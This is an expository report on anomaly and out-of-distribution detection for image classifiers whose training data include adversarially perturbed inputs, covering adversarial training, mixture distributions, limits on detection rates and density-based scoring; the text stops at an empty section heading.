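# Anomaly detection and out-of-distribution detection when the training data include adversarial examples

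## Adversarial examples, anomalies and out-of-distribution inputs

Anomaly detection finds inputs that look unusual compared with data taken as normal. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is similar, but its normal data are the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Engineers use it to catch inputs on which the model's output is likely to be unreliable. Both are common defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. But developers also train models on adversarial examples with correct labels, because this makes the models harder to fool. An altered input may then look unusual compared with ordinary data and still be the kind of input the model was trained on.

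*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) compares two image classifiers of the same design, both trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The standard classifier was trained only on clean photographs, and the other on batches of 32 in which the researchers had altered 16. Both were then tested on new photographs in which each pixel had been shifted by at most 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, in directions calculated to make a classifier fail. A person can still recognise what such a photograph shows. These changes reduced the standard classifier's accuracy from 78.4% to 27.2%, but the other's only from 77.6% to 74.5%.

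The altered beagle would naturally count as out of distribution for the standard classifier, which was trained without altered photographs, but not for the other classifier, because about half of its training images had been altered in the same way. Yet a detector that compares the photograph with a folder of clean photographs gives it the same score for both classifiers. Accuracy doesn't show whether a photograph is in distribution either, since the standard classifier gets 21.6% of clean photographs wrong, though they are clearly in distribution, and more than a quarter of the altered ones right.

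### Perturbed inputs and the size limit

Write $x$ for a clean input and $\delta$ for the change to it. A perturbed input is

$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The max norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, so $\varepsilon$ limits how much each pixel may change. Kurakin and colleagues give $\varepsilon$ in pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. Many other researchers rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.03.

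Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest way of choosing $\delta$, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the error that training minimizes, $\theta$ is the network's weights and $y$ is the correct label. The gradient shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the loss, and the method moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises it. Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes affect the output so much. If the model multiplies $n$ pixels by weights of average size $m$, the perturbation shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

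Definitions of an adversarial example differ on whether the attack has to succeed. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, count an input $x'$ as an adversarial example only if the model's output changes. Kurakin and colleagues use "adversarial image" for the output of the attack procedure, whether or not the network makes an error on it. The looser definition suits this report better, because under the strict one a photograph would stop being adversarial once someone trained a model that classified it correctly. From here on, "perturbed input" and "adversarial example" both mean an input altered on purpose to change a model's output, even if the attack fails.

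### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on perturbed inputs that carry their correct labels, alone or together with clean ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

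$D$ is the distribution of clean labelled examples and $S$ is the set of allowed changes, usually all those of size at most $\varepsilon$. The inner maximisation finds the change that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to keep this worst-case loss low.

In practice, the training program takes each batch of clean images and moves each image to a random point within its $\varepsilon$ limit. It then takes several small gradient steps that raise the loss, pulling the image back inside the limit whenever a step overshoots. This procedure is called projected gradient descent (PGD). Finally, the program updates the weights as usual, using the altered images and their original labels. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem guarantees that such an update lowers the worst-case loss, even though the worst case changes with the weights. Real networks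 are not smooth and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, so Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the loss fell steadily in their experiments. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% after a 20-step attack at $\varepsilon = 8$.

Many developers mix clean and perturbed inputs instead. The loss that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed is a weighted sum:

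$$\alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

They set $\alpha = 0.5$. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call this version Hybrid-AT to distinguish it from classical adversarial training, which uses only perturbed inputs ($\alpha = 0$).

The weight $\alpha$ is different from the perturbed share $\lambda$, which is the fraction of inputs that are perturbed. The weight affects how strongly training pushes the network to get perturbed inputs right, but it doesn't change $\lambda$. A detector's reference set has a perturbed share but no such weight. In training, the two can differ considerably. Kurakin and colleagues perturbed half of each batch but gave each perturbed image 0.3 times the weight of a clean one, so $\lambda$ was 0.5 while the clean images had about 77% of the total weight in the loss.

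Developers have reasons to choose quite different shares of adversarially perturbed images for their training data. In the ImageNet runs of *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019), training on equal numbers of clean and perturbed images gave 78.0% accuracy on clean images and 20.9% under a 2,000-step attack, while training on perturbed images alone gave 62.3% and 39.2%. Two models described as "adversarially trained" can therefore have very different training distributions.

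### How a detector works

A detector begins with a reference set, the inputs that define normal. From these its designer fits a score, a function that turns any new input into one number for how unusual it is. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, lists the main families of score, among them the negative logarithm of an estimated probability density and the distance to the nearest reference points. One that recurs in work on neural networks is the Mahalanobis distance,

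$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the reference set and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix, which records how far the data spread in each direction. Dietterich fits these two quantities to 100 points that form a tilted, elongated cloud with its centre near (2, 2). The point (3, −2) lies about 4 units from the fitted mean, and its Mahalanobis distance works out at 3.8. The point (3, 5.8) is just as far from the mean by ruler but has a Mahalanobis distance of only 2.0, because the cloud stretches that way.

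The detector then raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Designers usually set the threshold on a calibration set, which may differ from the set used to fit the score. The false-positive rate is the share of normal inputs that the detector flags. To hold it at 5%, designers set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of held-out normal inputs, which requires no abnormal inputs. The detection rate is the share of abnormal inputs that the detector flags. Fixing it in advance requires a sample of abnormal inputs, or at least an estimate of how their scores would be distributed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes this procedure as a hypothesis test on a single sample. The null hypothesis is that the input came from the reference distribution, and an alarm rejects it. An input that raises no alarm may still be abnormal, because failing to reject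 the null hypothesis does not show that it is true.

Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random abnormal input scores above a random normal one, so chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A detector with a high AUROC can still make many errors at a particular threshold. Dietterich cites a Mahalanobis detector on a CIFAR-10 classifier that had an AUROC of 0.94 with photographs of house numbers as the abnormal inputs. At the threshold that sorted 95% of one kind of image correctly, it sorted only 54.5% of the other kind correctly. AUROC is more misleading when abnormal inputs are rare, and Ahmed and Courville (2020) decline to use it in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies* for that reason. If one input in a thousand is abnormal, and a detector catches 95% of those at a false-positive rate of 5%, fewer than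 2% of its alarms are real.

A score may also measure something other than what its user intends. For example, many detectors flag inputs on which a classifier is unsure of its label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that being unsure of an input's label is different from the input coming from another distribution. Results on perturbed inputs support this objection. One of the networks that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked misclassified 89.4% of perturbed handwritten digits with an average confidence of 97.6%, so a detector that flags low confidence would have missed most of them.

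### Anomalous relative to a reference, OOD relative to a model

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, define an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from "some concept of normality". They make this exact by writing $p^+$ for the probability density of normal data and calling $x$ anomalous when

$$p^+(x) \le \tau,$$

with $\tau$ low enough that normal data seldom fall below it. Nothing in the formula says what $p^+$ should be. The user supplies it. One of their examples is the weather: a mean daily temperature below freezing is an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but not in the Antarctic. The definition from 1969 that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) quotes is just as relative, since it makes an outlier a matter of marked deviation from the other members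 of the same sample.

Other authors define anomalies by origin. Dietterich defines an anomaly as a point that came from a different process than the nominal data. This definition usually agrees with the density-based one, but the two can disagree on perturbed inputs. If an altered photograph falls in a region where clean photographs are common, it is an anomaly by origin but not by density, and no detector that uses only the photograph can reliably identify it. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) states the general limit that error-free detection is impossible where the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data overlap.

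Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Ahmed and Courville note that OOD detection is also called anomaly, novelty or outlier detection, and Ruff and colleagues deliberately merge the last three because the methods are essentially the same. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) distinguishes between them. In its example, horses are normal, a zebra is an anomaly, and a Falabella, a very small breed of horse, is an outlier. Karunanayake and colleagues treat anomaly detection and OOD detection as separate tasks with different aims.

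*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) records a dispute over the term OOD. Some researchers reserve it for inputs from classes that were absent from training, while others include changes of style or context. Under the narrow definition, the altered beagle is not OOD for either classifier, because beagles were in the training data of both, and the question no longer arises. Ahmed and Courville lean towards this view. They want a model to handle changes that don't affect meaning, such as a different camera, and to flag only changes of meaning. That is reasonable for a model that can handle such changes, but the standard classifier can't, with an accuracy of 27.2%, so a warning would be useful to its operator even though the class is familiar.

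From here on, "OOD detection" means anomaly detection whose reference is the model's training distribution. We therefore need to state the reference set when we call an input anomalous, and the model when we call it OOD. The altered beagle is OOD for the standard classifier but in-distribution for the adversarially trained one. It may be anomalous relative to clean photographs whichever model is used, but we would have to measure whether its density among them is really low. Neither term covers mechanistic anomalies, in which an ordinary input triggers an unusual process inside the model.

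### Stored data and fed data

"Training distribution" can mean the distribution of the stored dataset or the distribution of the inputs the network actually received, and this ambiguity is a major source of confusion. The two are nearly the same in standard training. They differ in adversarial training because the training program makes new perturbed inputs for each update and doesn't add them to the stored dataset. Kurakin and colleagues' stored dataset, for example, was ImageNet, with no perturbed images in it.

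The usual notation obscures the difference. In the min-max problem above, the expectation is over clean examples from $D$, and the perturbation is applied inside it. Karunanayake and colleagues define in-distribution data by the distribution from which the training set came, and their formula for adversarial training also perturbs inputs after drawing them from that set. Under a literal reading, perturbed images would be OOD even for a model trained only on them. *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* (Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) has a related problem. It defines anomalies as test samples that do not conform to the distribution of the training data, and it classes adversarial examples as "intentional anomalies". Both statements hold for a standard classifier, but they conflict for an adversarially trained one unless "training data" means the stored dataset, before perturbation.

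Ordinary practice favours the "fed" meaning of "training distribution". Mądry and colleagues also cropped and flipped their CIFAR-10 images at random during training, as most people do. It would be odd to call a mirrored photograph OOD for a network trained on thousands of them just because no mirrored copy was on disk. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that people usually augment data with changes they expect to meet in use, whereas adversarial perturbations are unlikely to occur naturally. This difference is a good reason to keep a separate name, the clean distribution, for the distribution of unaltered inputs. But the network still received the perturbed inputs, so "training distribution" below means everything fed to the model, including them.

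In this sense, adversarial training makes adversarial examples in-distribution only if they are of the same kind and size as those used in training. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on one-step perturbations, with $\varepsilon$ drawn at random between 0 and 16. When they tested it on a multi-step attack at $\varepsilon = 8$, well within that range, accuracy fell to 3.0%, hardly better than the standard network's 1.8%. The training data included no multi-step perturbations, so adversarial training does not by itself make them in-distribution for this network. Even for perturbations of the same kind and size, the match is approximate, because each training perturbation targets the network as it stood at that step, while an attacker at test time targets the finished network.

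### Correct labels and an attacker's labels

Poisoning is a second way for perturbed inputs to reach a training set. An attacker plants training examples to corrupt what the model learns. In the version relevant here, the attacker also chooses the labels for the altered inputs, so an altered picture of a beagle might be labelled "teapot". In adversarial training, the altered picture keeps the label "beagle". Goodfellow and colleagues describe this labelling as a heuristic that copies labels from nearby points, which is sound as long as $\varepsilon$ is too small to change what the picture shows.

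A detector that uses only inputs cannot distinguish the two situations. $p(x)$ does not depend on labels, so if the poisoner supplies as many altered pictures as the developer would have, the training distribution over inputs is identical and the altered beagle is equally in-distribution in both. Because the labels on the altered pictures differ, one model learns to ignore the alteration, while the other learns to predict the poisoner's label when the alteration is present. An in-distribution result therefore indicates that the model was trained on similar inputs, but doesn't show what it learned from them.

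When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on correctly labelled adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method, which uses the true label to compute the perturbation, the network became much more accurate on perturbed photographs than on clean ones. They call this label leaking. They attribute it to the one-step perturbation being so simple and predictable that the network learned to recognise it and infer the true label from it. The effect disappeared with attacks that did not use the true label, and for their main experiments they chose an attack that pushes each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

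## How the reference set decides what gets flagged

An adversarially trained network receives inputs from two sources. With a perturbed share of $\lambda$, its training distribution is

$$P = (1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,P_{\text{perturbed}}.$$

Training data that combine clean and perturbed inputs form what statisticians call a mixture, in which each input is perturbed with probability $\lambda$ and clean otherwise. $\lambda$ is 0 for the standard classifier, 0.5 for the network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on half-perturbed batches, and 1 in classical adversarial training. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, pair each clean batch of photographs with a perturbed copy and describe the result as "a two-component mixture distribution".

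Researchers in anomaly detection use the same formula for a different problem, where the reference data contain unnoticed anomalies. Ruff and colleagues give the example of an industrial machine that had already begun to wear out while engineers were recording its normal behaviour. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) traces the formula to the statistician Peter Huber, and *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) still starts from it, with the condition that anomalies make up less than half of the data. Adversarial training often breaks this condition, since $\lambda$ is commonly 0.5 or 1. But the developer chose $\lambda$ and knows which inputs are perturbed, while an engineer with contaminated data usually doesn't know what share of the data is anomalous or which points are anomalies.

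The mixture explains how an input can be very rare among clean inputs and still common in training. For any set of inputs $A$,

$$P(A) \ge \lambda\, P_{\text{perturbed}}(A),$$

however small $P_{\text{clean}}(A)$ is. Suppose each input is a single number, clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $N(0,1)$, and perturbed inputs follow $N(4,1)$. Only about one clean input in 740 falls between 3 and 5, but 68% of perturbed inputs do. If a tenth of the training inputs are perturbed, 6.9% of all training inputs fall in that range, about 50 times the clean figure. This example is only an illustration, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Real photographs have many thousands of dimensions, and nobody should expect their perturbed versions to sit four standard deviations away.

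### A limit on detection

Suppose a designer sets the alarm threshold so that the detector flags at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the mixed data. Write $F$ for the share of clean inputs that it flags and $D$ for the share of perturbed inputs, which is the detection rate. The flagged share of the mixture is a weighted average of the two:

$$(1-\lambda)F + \lambda D \le \alpha.$$

Since $F$ can't be negative, $\lambda D \le \alpha$, and therefore

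$$D \le \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}.$$

If half the data are perturbed and the threshold flags 1% of the mixture, the detector catches at most 2% of the perturbed inputs. If the threshold flags 5%, the detector catches at most 10%. These limits hold for any score, from a simple distance to the output of a neural network, because the threshold fixes what fraction of inputs is flagged and the score only affects which ones.

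The limit assumes that new perturbed inputs follow the same distribution as those in the calibration set. The detector may catch a different kind of attack far more often, or less often. The limit also doesn't restrict the detection rate when $\lambda$, the perturbed share of the calibration set, is below $\alpha$. If one calibration input in a thousand is perturbed and the detector may flag one in a hundred, it can flag every perturbed input using only a tenth of its permitted flags. The value of $\lambda$ can be very different from the share of attacks among later inputs.

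So far the argument treats the distributions as known exactly, but a version of it holds for finite samples too. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, work with a common way of setting thresholds called conformal prediction. The detector computes scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for the calibration inputs and compares the new input's score with them:

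$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}.$$

The detector raises an alarm when $\hat p \le \alpha$, meaning that few calibration inputs scored as high as the new input. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, and the designer fitted the score on separate data, the chance of an alarm is at most $\alpha$ for any $n$. When that distribution is the mixture, the weighted average above implies that the detection rate, averaged over possible calibration sets, is at most $\alpha/\lambda$.

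### Fitting the score and setting the threshold

The designer uses a reference set to fit the score, which determines how inputs rank, and to set the threshold, which determines how far down that ranking inputs get flagged. Perturbed inputs affect these two uses very differently, but one set often serves both. For instance, *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) uses a single labelled dataset that contains no anomalies and that the classifier was not trained on. It compares the classifier's internal representations of each new input with those of this set, and estimates the false-positive rate on the same set.

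The Gaussian example shows how large the effect is. The score is the distance from the mean of the reference set. (Dividing by the fitted standard deviation, as the Mahalanobis distance does, would rescale every score equally and change none of the results below.) With a clean reference set, the mean is 0, and a threshold of 2.58 flags 1% of clean inputs, half in each tail, and 92% of perturbed inputs. If a tenth of the reference set is perturbed, the mean moves to 0.4. The table below gives results for each combination of fitting and calibration data, with $\lambda = 0.1$ in the mixture and the threshold set to flag 1% of the calibration distribution.

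| Score fitted on | Threshold set on | Alarm when | Clean inputs flagged | Perturbed inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | distance from 0 exceeds 2.58 | 1% | 92% |
| mixture | clean | distance from 0.4 exceeds 2.76 | 1% | 80% |
| clean | mixture | distance from 0 exceeds 5.28 | under 0.001% | 10% |
| mixture | mixture | distance from 0.4 exceeds 4.88 | under 0.001% | 10% |

Fitting the score on the mixture lowers the detection rate by 12 percentage points, while setting the threshold on the mixture lowers it by more than 80. With the threshold set this way, fitting the score on clean data doesn't help, because the detection rate is already at its upper limit of $0.01/0.1$. Nearly all the permitted alarms go to the most extreme perturbed inputs and almost no clean inputs are flagged, so an operator who looked only at false alarms would think the detector worked unusually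 well.

AUROC would not reveal the problem either, because it doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC is 0.995 with the clean reference and 0.986 when a tenth of the fitted reference is perturbed. The detector still ranks inputs nearly as well, and the operator loses the detections only when the threshold is set in the wrong place.

When perturbed inputs make up a larger share of the reference set, the ranking fails too. At $\lambda = 0.25$ the mean is 1 and AUROC falls to 0.92. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the mean is 2, halfway between the two groups. Clean and perturbed inputs then have the same distribution of distances from the mean, so AUROC is exactly 0.5 and every threshold flags the same fraction of both groups. If all the reference inputs are perturbed, the detector ranks clean inputs as more unusual than perturbed ones, and AUROC for detecting perturbed inputs is 0.005. A score based on the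 mixture's density also gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5 at $\lambda = 0.5$, since the density is symmetric about 2.

Xie and colleagues describe a related problem in batch normalization layers, which many image classifiers use to rescale features by the mean and variance of the current batch. They argue that a single mean and variance, computed over clean and perturbed images together, describes neither group correctly, just as a mean of 2 describes neither group in the example. They therefore keep separate statistics for each group.

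There is good evidence that contaminated data harm real detectors through both jobs. For fitting, *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (2022) cites earlier findings that detectors become less accurate when the training set contains anomalies. The usual response, which the paper calls "Blind" training, is to fit the detector as if the data were clean and hope that the anomalies are too few to matter. That is reasonable when a factory log includes a few worn machines, but hardly so when half the photographs in a batch are perturbed.

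Bashari and colleagues tested how anomalies in the calibration data affect the threshold. They used CIFAR-10 images as normal data and drew anomalies from six other image collections, including handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. They contaminated the fitting and calibration data at the same rate, then used the same fitted detector to compare thresholds set with and without the anomalies in the calibration data. With 5% contamination and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the clean threshold detected 1.96 times as many anomalies as the contaminated one, which flagged only 0.4% of normal images. The ratio fell to 1.55 at 3% contamination and 1.17 at 1%, so some of the loss remains even at $\lambda = \alpha$, where the limit no longer binds. The loss was smaller at a target false-positive rate of 3%, where the ratio for 5% contamination was 1.45.

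Bashari and colleagues also prove a bound on the false-positive rate that amounts to the weighted average above, solved for the clean inputs:

$$F = \frac{\alpha - \lambda D}{1-\lambda} = \alpha - \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,(D-\alpha).$$

When anomalies in the calibration set score higher than normal inputs, $D$ exceeds $\alpha$ and the detector raises fewer false alarms than intended. This is the usual case, so contaminated calibration tends to keep false alarms low but miss more anomalies. If the anomalies score low, the detector can raise more false alarms than intended. Bashari and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the anomalies are not adversarial, but one can't simply carry that assumption over to perturbed inputs. Suppose half the calibration set consists of inputs that an attacker designed to look typical to the detector, so that $D$ is close to 0. A threshold that flags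 1% of the calibration set then flags about 2% of clean inputs, twice the intended rate.

### Low density and outside the support

People use "out of distribution" both for inputs that are improbable and for inputs that could not have occurred. Inputs of the second kind lie outside the distribution's support, which is roughly the region where it puts any probability at all. A rare group of perturbed inputs in the training data has low density but lies inside the support.

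The Gaussian example can't show this difference because a normal distribution gives every number some density, so 4 was already within the clean support. Suppose instead that clean inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and perturbed inputs evenly between 2 and 3. For a model trained only on clean inputs, 2.5 lies outside the support. If one training input in a thousand is perturbed, the density at 2.5 rises from zero to 0.001, compared with 0.999 in the clean range. A training run of a million inputs would then include about 1,000 between 2 and 3, each with its correct label.

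A detector that flags the least dense 1% of this mixture still flags every perturbed input. These inputs are OOD as defined here, because they are improbable under the training distribution, even though the model has trained on a thousand like them. If the perturbed share rises to 10%, the same rule can flag at most a tenth of them. The detector therefore stops flagging all perturbed inputs once their share $\lambda$ exceeds the flagged fraction $\alpha$, though what the model has learned from them need not change at that point.

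Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) that error-free detection is impossible where the supports of normal and abnormal data overlap. For an adversarially trained model, the training distribution $P$ includes $P_{\text{perturbed}}$ with weight $\lambda$, so no detector can perfectly separate perturbed inputs from $P$. A detector could still, in principle, perfectly separate perturbed inputs from clean ones if their supports do not overlap.

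Researchers disagree about how often supports overlap in practice. The dispute arose after generative models, which estimate the density of their training data, assigned higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 animals and vehicles they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues think the supports are disjoint, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from CIFAR-10 even with infinitely many samples. If so, the true density of a house number is zero, and the models must have estimated it badly. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, are more sceptical. They point out that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either set of images would make its density positive everywhere, and that geometric intuitions are unreliable in so many dimensions.

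I think Zhang and colleagues have the more natural reading for house numbers. The right reading is much less clear for perturbed photographs, which differ from clean ones by a few brightness steps per pixel. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On robust overfitting*, note that some researchers place adversarial examples outside the region that natural data occupy, while others place them inside it at low density. Tian and Mao assume the second view in their theory, but only measurements on real images can settle which view is right.

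### Changes of coordinates

Density has a further weakness as a measure of abnormality, because it depends on how the data are written down. Le Lan and Dinh base their main argument on this. Let $f$ be an invertible change of coordinates, such as a different brightness scale for pixels. Since one can always convert back, the new description contains exactly the same information. But the density becomes

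$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|^{-1}.$$

The last factor measures how much $f$ stretches space around $x$. The density falls where $f$ pulls points apart and rises where it pushes them together, so $f$ can reverse which of two inputs has the higher density.

In the Gaussian example, we can replace each number with the share of clean inputs below it, so 0 becomes 0.5 and 4 becomes 0.99997. In the original coordinates, the density at 4 was about 3,000 times lower than at 0, and a detector that flags low density would have flagged 4. In the new coordinates, clean inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so both points have a density of 1 and the detector can't rank one as more anomalous than the other. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) also studies this effect with Gaussian data, using $N(0,1)$ for the ordinary background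 and $N(1,1)$ for the signal in each of two dimensions. It gives an analytic case in which a density-based search fails after a change of variables.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for almost any ranking of the inputs, there is a change of coordinates in which density produces that ranking. They also prove that, in two or more dimensions, one can swap the densities of a chosen normal input and a chosen anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The second result means that a designer cannot reliably identify anomalies by transforming the data to follow a standard Gaussian and flagging points far from its centre, because many transformations lead to the same Gaussian but place individual inputs differently.

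One of their examples uses 15,625 generated pixels and no exotic transformation. Nearly all the pixels are close to black, with a few white ones that any viewer would pick out as odd. But the white pixels have almost identical values, while the black ones are spread over a region a thousand times larger, so the two groups have the same density. A perfect density model flags a particular shade of dark grey instead. The same could happen with perturbed inputs. Their density depends on how tightly they cluster as well as on their share of the training data, so a small $\lambda$ doesn't guarantee a low density.

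Le Lan and Dinh's argument assumes that, with unlimited data, a detector should flag the same inputs whatever coordinates are used to describe them, and not everybody will accept this. They admit that people rarely choose input features to defeat a detector, so the worst cases in their proofs are unlikely to occur by accident. But the usual coordinates weren't chosen to suit detectors either. Pixel values come from a camera's sensor and processing, which manufacturers tuned to produce pictures people like. The argument shows that any success of density-based detection depends on the representation as well as the reference set, but it doesn't show that the method fails on photographs.

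A change of coordinates does not alter the share of inputs in a given set, so the limit $\alpha/\lambda$ holds in any coordinates. The ratio of two densities at the same point does not change either, because the same stretching factor appears in both and cancels. However, using that ratio requires a second distribution for comparison.

### What labels add

The developer of an adversarially trained model has such a distribution available, because the training program can keep a record of which inputs it altered. With inputs labelled "clean" and "perturbed", a designer can estimate the likelihood ratio

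$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{perturbed}}(x)}{p_{\text{clean}}(x)}.$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that among all tests with a given false-positive rate, the one that flags the largest values of $r$ has the highest detection rate. In the Gaussian example, $r(x) = e^{4x-8}$, which increases with $x$, so the best detector flags everything above 2.33. It catches 95% of perturbed inputs while flagging 1% of clean ones. Flagging by distance from the clean mean caught only 92%, because half of its false alarms were on large negative numbers, where perturbed inputs almost never occur.

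Labels make a much bigger difference when perturbed inputs lie among clean ones. Suppose the attack moves inputs to a tight cluster around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Distance from the clean mean flags none of them, since 0.5 is a typical value for clean inputs. The likelihood ratio is high there because the cluster is dense. A band around 0.5 that contains 1% of clean inputs contains 84% of the perturbed ones.

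Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, show that the designer doesn't even need a label on each input. It is enough to have one clean sample and one unlabelled sample from the mixture. Dividing the mixture's density by the clean density gives

$$\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{clean}}(x)} = (1-\lambda) + \lambda\, r(x).$$

For any $\lambda$ above zero, this quantity increases with $r(x)$, so it ranks inputs in the same order. A designer can train an ordinary classifier to tell the clean sample from the mixed one and use its output as the score, without knowing $\lambda$. The half-perturbed set gave an AUROC of 0.5 as the only reference, but it would support the optimal detector if the designer also had a clean sample. A smaller $\lambda$ requires more data, since the error bound that Blanchard and colleagues prove grows in proportion to $1/\lambda$. The designer must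 still set the threshold on clean inputs, because on the mixture the limit $\alpha/\lambda$ applies to the likelihood ratio as it does to any other score.

Blanchard and colleagues also point out that detectors that use only clean data assume anomalies are spread evenly over the region that clean data occupy. Flagging low density is the optimal rule under that assumption. Adversarial examples would rarely be spread this way, since attackers choose their perturbations to change a model's output.

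The likelihood ratio has the opposite weakness, because it is optimal only for the perturbations that supplied its numerator. If an attacker pushed inputs down to $N(-4,1)$ instead of up to $N(4,1)$, the detector that flags everything above 2.33 would miss practically all of them, while plain distance from the clean mean would still catch 92%. Zhang and colleagues prove that any score based on a single input does no better than chance on some abnormal distributions. For example, distance from zero can't detect an attack that flips the sign of every negative clean input, because every distance stays the same. Raghuram and colleagues report that, in practice, detectors trained on known attacks often fail on new ones, which is why they fit their own detector on natural inputs only.

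### Which perturbed inputs are in-distribution

In adversarial training, $P_{\text{perturbed}}$ depends on the attack, the limit on perturbation size and the network's current weights, so it changes during training, though we have treated it as fixed so far. Tian and Mao define the induced distribution at training step $t$ as the distribution of perturbed inputs that the attack produces from clean data against the weights $\theta_t$. The perturbed part of the training data is a mixture of the induced distributions from all steps, and an attacker who targets the finished network produces inputs whose distribution is closest to the last of these.

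Tian and Mao also measured how much the induced distribution changes. They adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a 10-step PGD attack at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and saved the weights at a series of checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they perturbed the training and test sets against the saved weights, trained a new network from scratch on the perturbed training set in the standard way, and tested it on the perturbed test set. The new networks' average error was 3.6% for the 80th checkpoint and 23.9% for the 120th. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it rose from 19% to 49%. The clean images, the attack and the size limit were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the weights that the attack targeted.

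As training went on, perturbed images also moved closer to their clean originals on average, but the directions of the perturbations became more varied. Tian and Mao suspect that the boundary between the network's classes grew more complicated as the network memorised its training data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, however, the error of the newly trained networks stayed low throughout. The experiment shows that $P_{\text{perturbed}}$ can change substantially within one training run, but it measures how hard each distribution is to learn rather than how far apart the distributions are, so it doesn't show how well a detector could separate them.

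The perturbation limit chosen before training also affects which inputs count as in-distribution. Xie and colleagues used PGD with $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 4 brightness steps out of 255, while Tian and Mao set a limit of 8. If a beagle photo is altered by 8 steps per pixel, the change is larger than any perturbation in Xie and colleagues' training data, so their training is no reason to call the altered photo in-distribution for their networks.

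The limit on detection can be extended to new attacks. Let $P_{\text{new}}$ be the distribution of inputs from the new attack and $D_{\text{new}}$ the share of them that the detector flags. The total variation distance between two distributions, written TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of inputs. The inputs that raise an alarm are one such set, so

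$$D_{\text{new}} \le \frac{\alpha}{\lambda} + \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{new}}, P_{\text{perturbed}}).$$

The detector will miss most of a new attack that closely resembles the old one. If the two attacks differ greatly, the limit is loose, and the detector may catch the new attack or miss it. For example, the detector in the last row of the table bases both its score and its threshold on a mixture that is one-tenth perturbed. It flags 10% of the $N(4,1)$ inputs that were in its reference set. An attack that shifts inputs by 6 instead of 4 produces $N(6,1)$, and the detector flags 76% of these, just under the 78% that the inequality allows. An attack that shifts inputs by only 2 was also absent from the reference set, but the detector flags only about 1 in 2,000 of its inputs. The detector flags the larger shift because few reference inputs lie that far out, and it misses the smaller one because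 its inputs fall between the clean and perturbed reference inputs.

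## Do clean and perturbed inputs form separate distributions?

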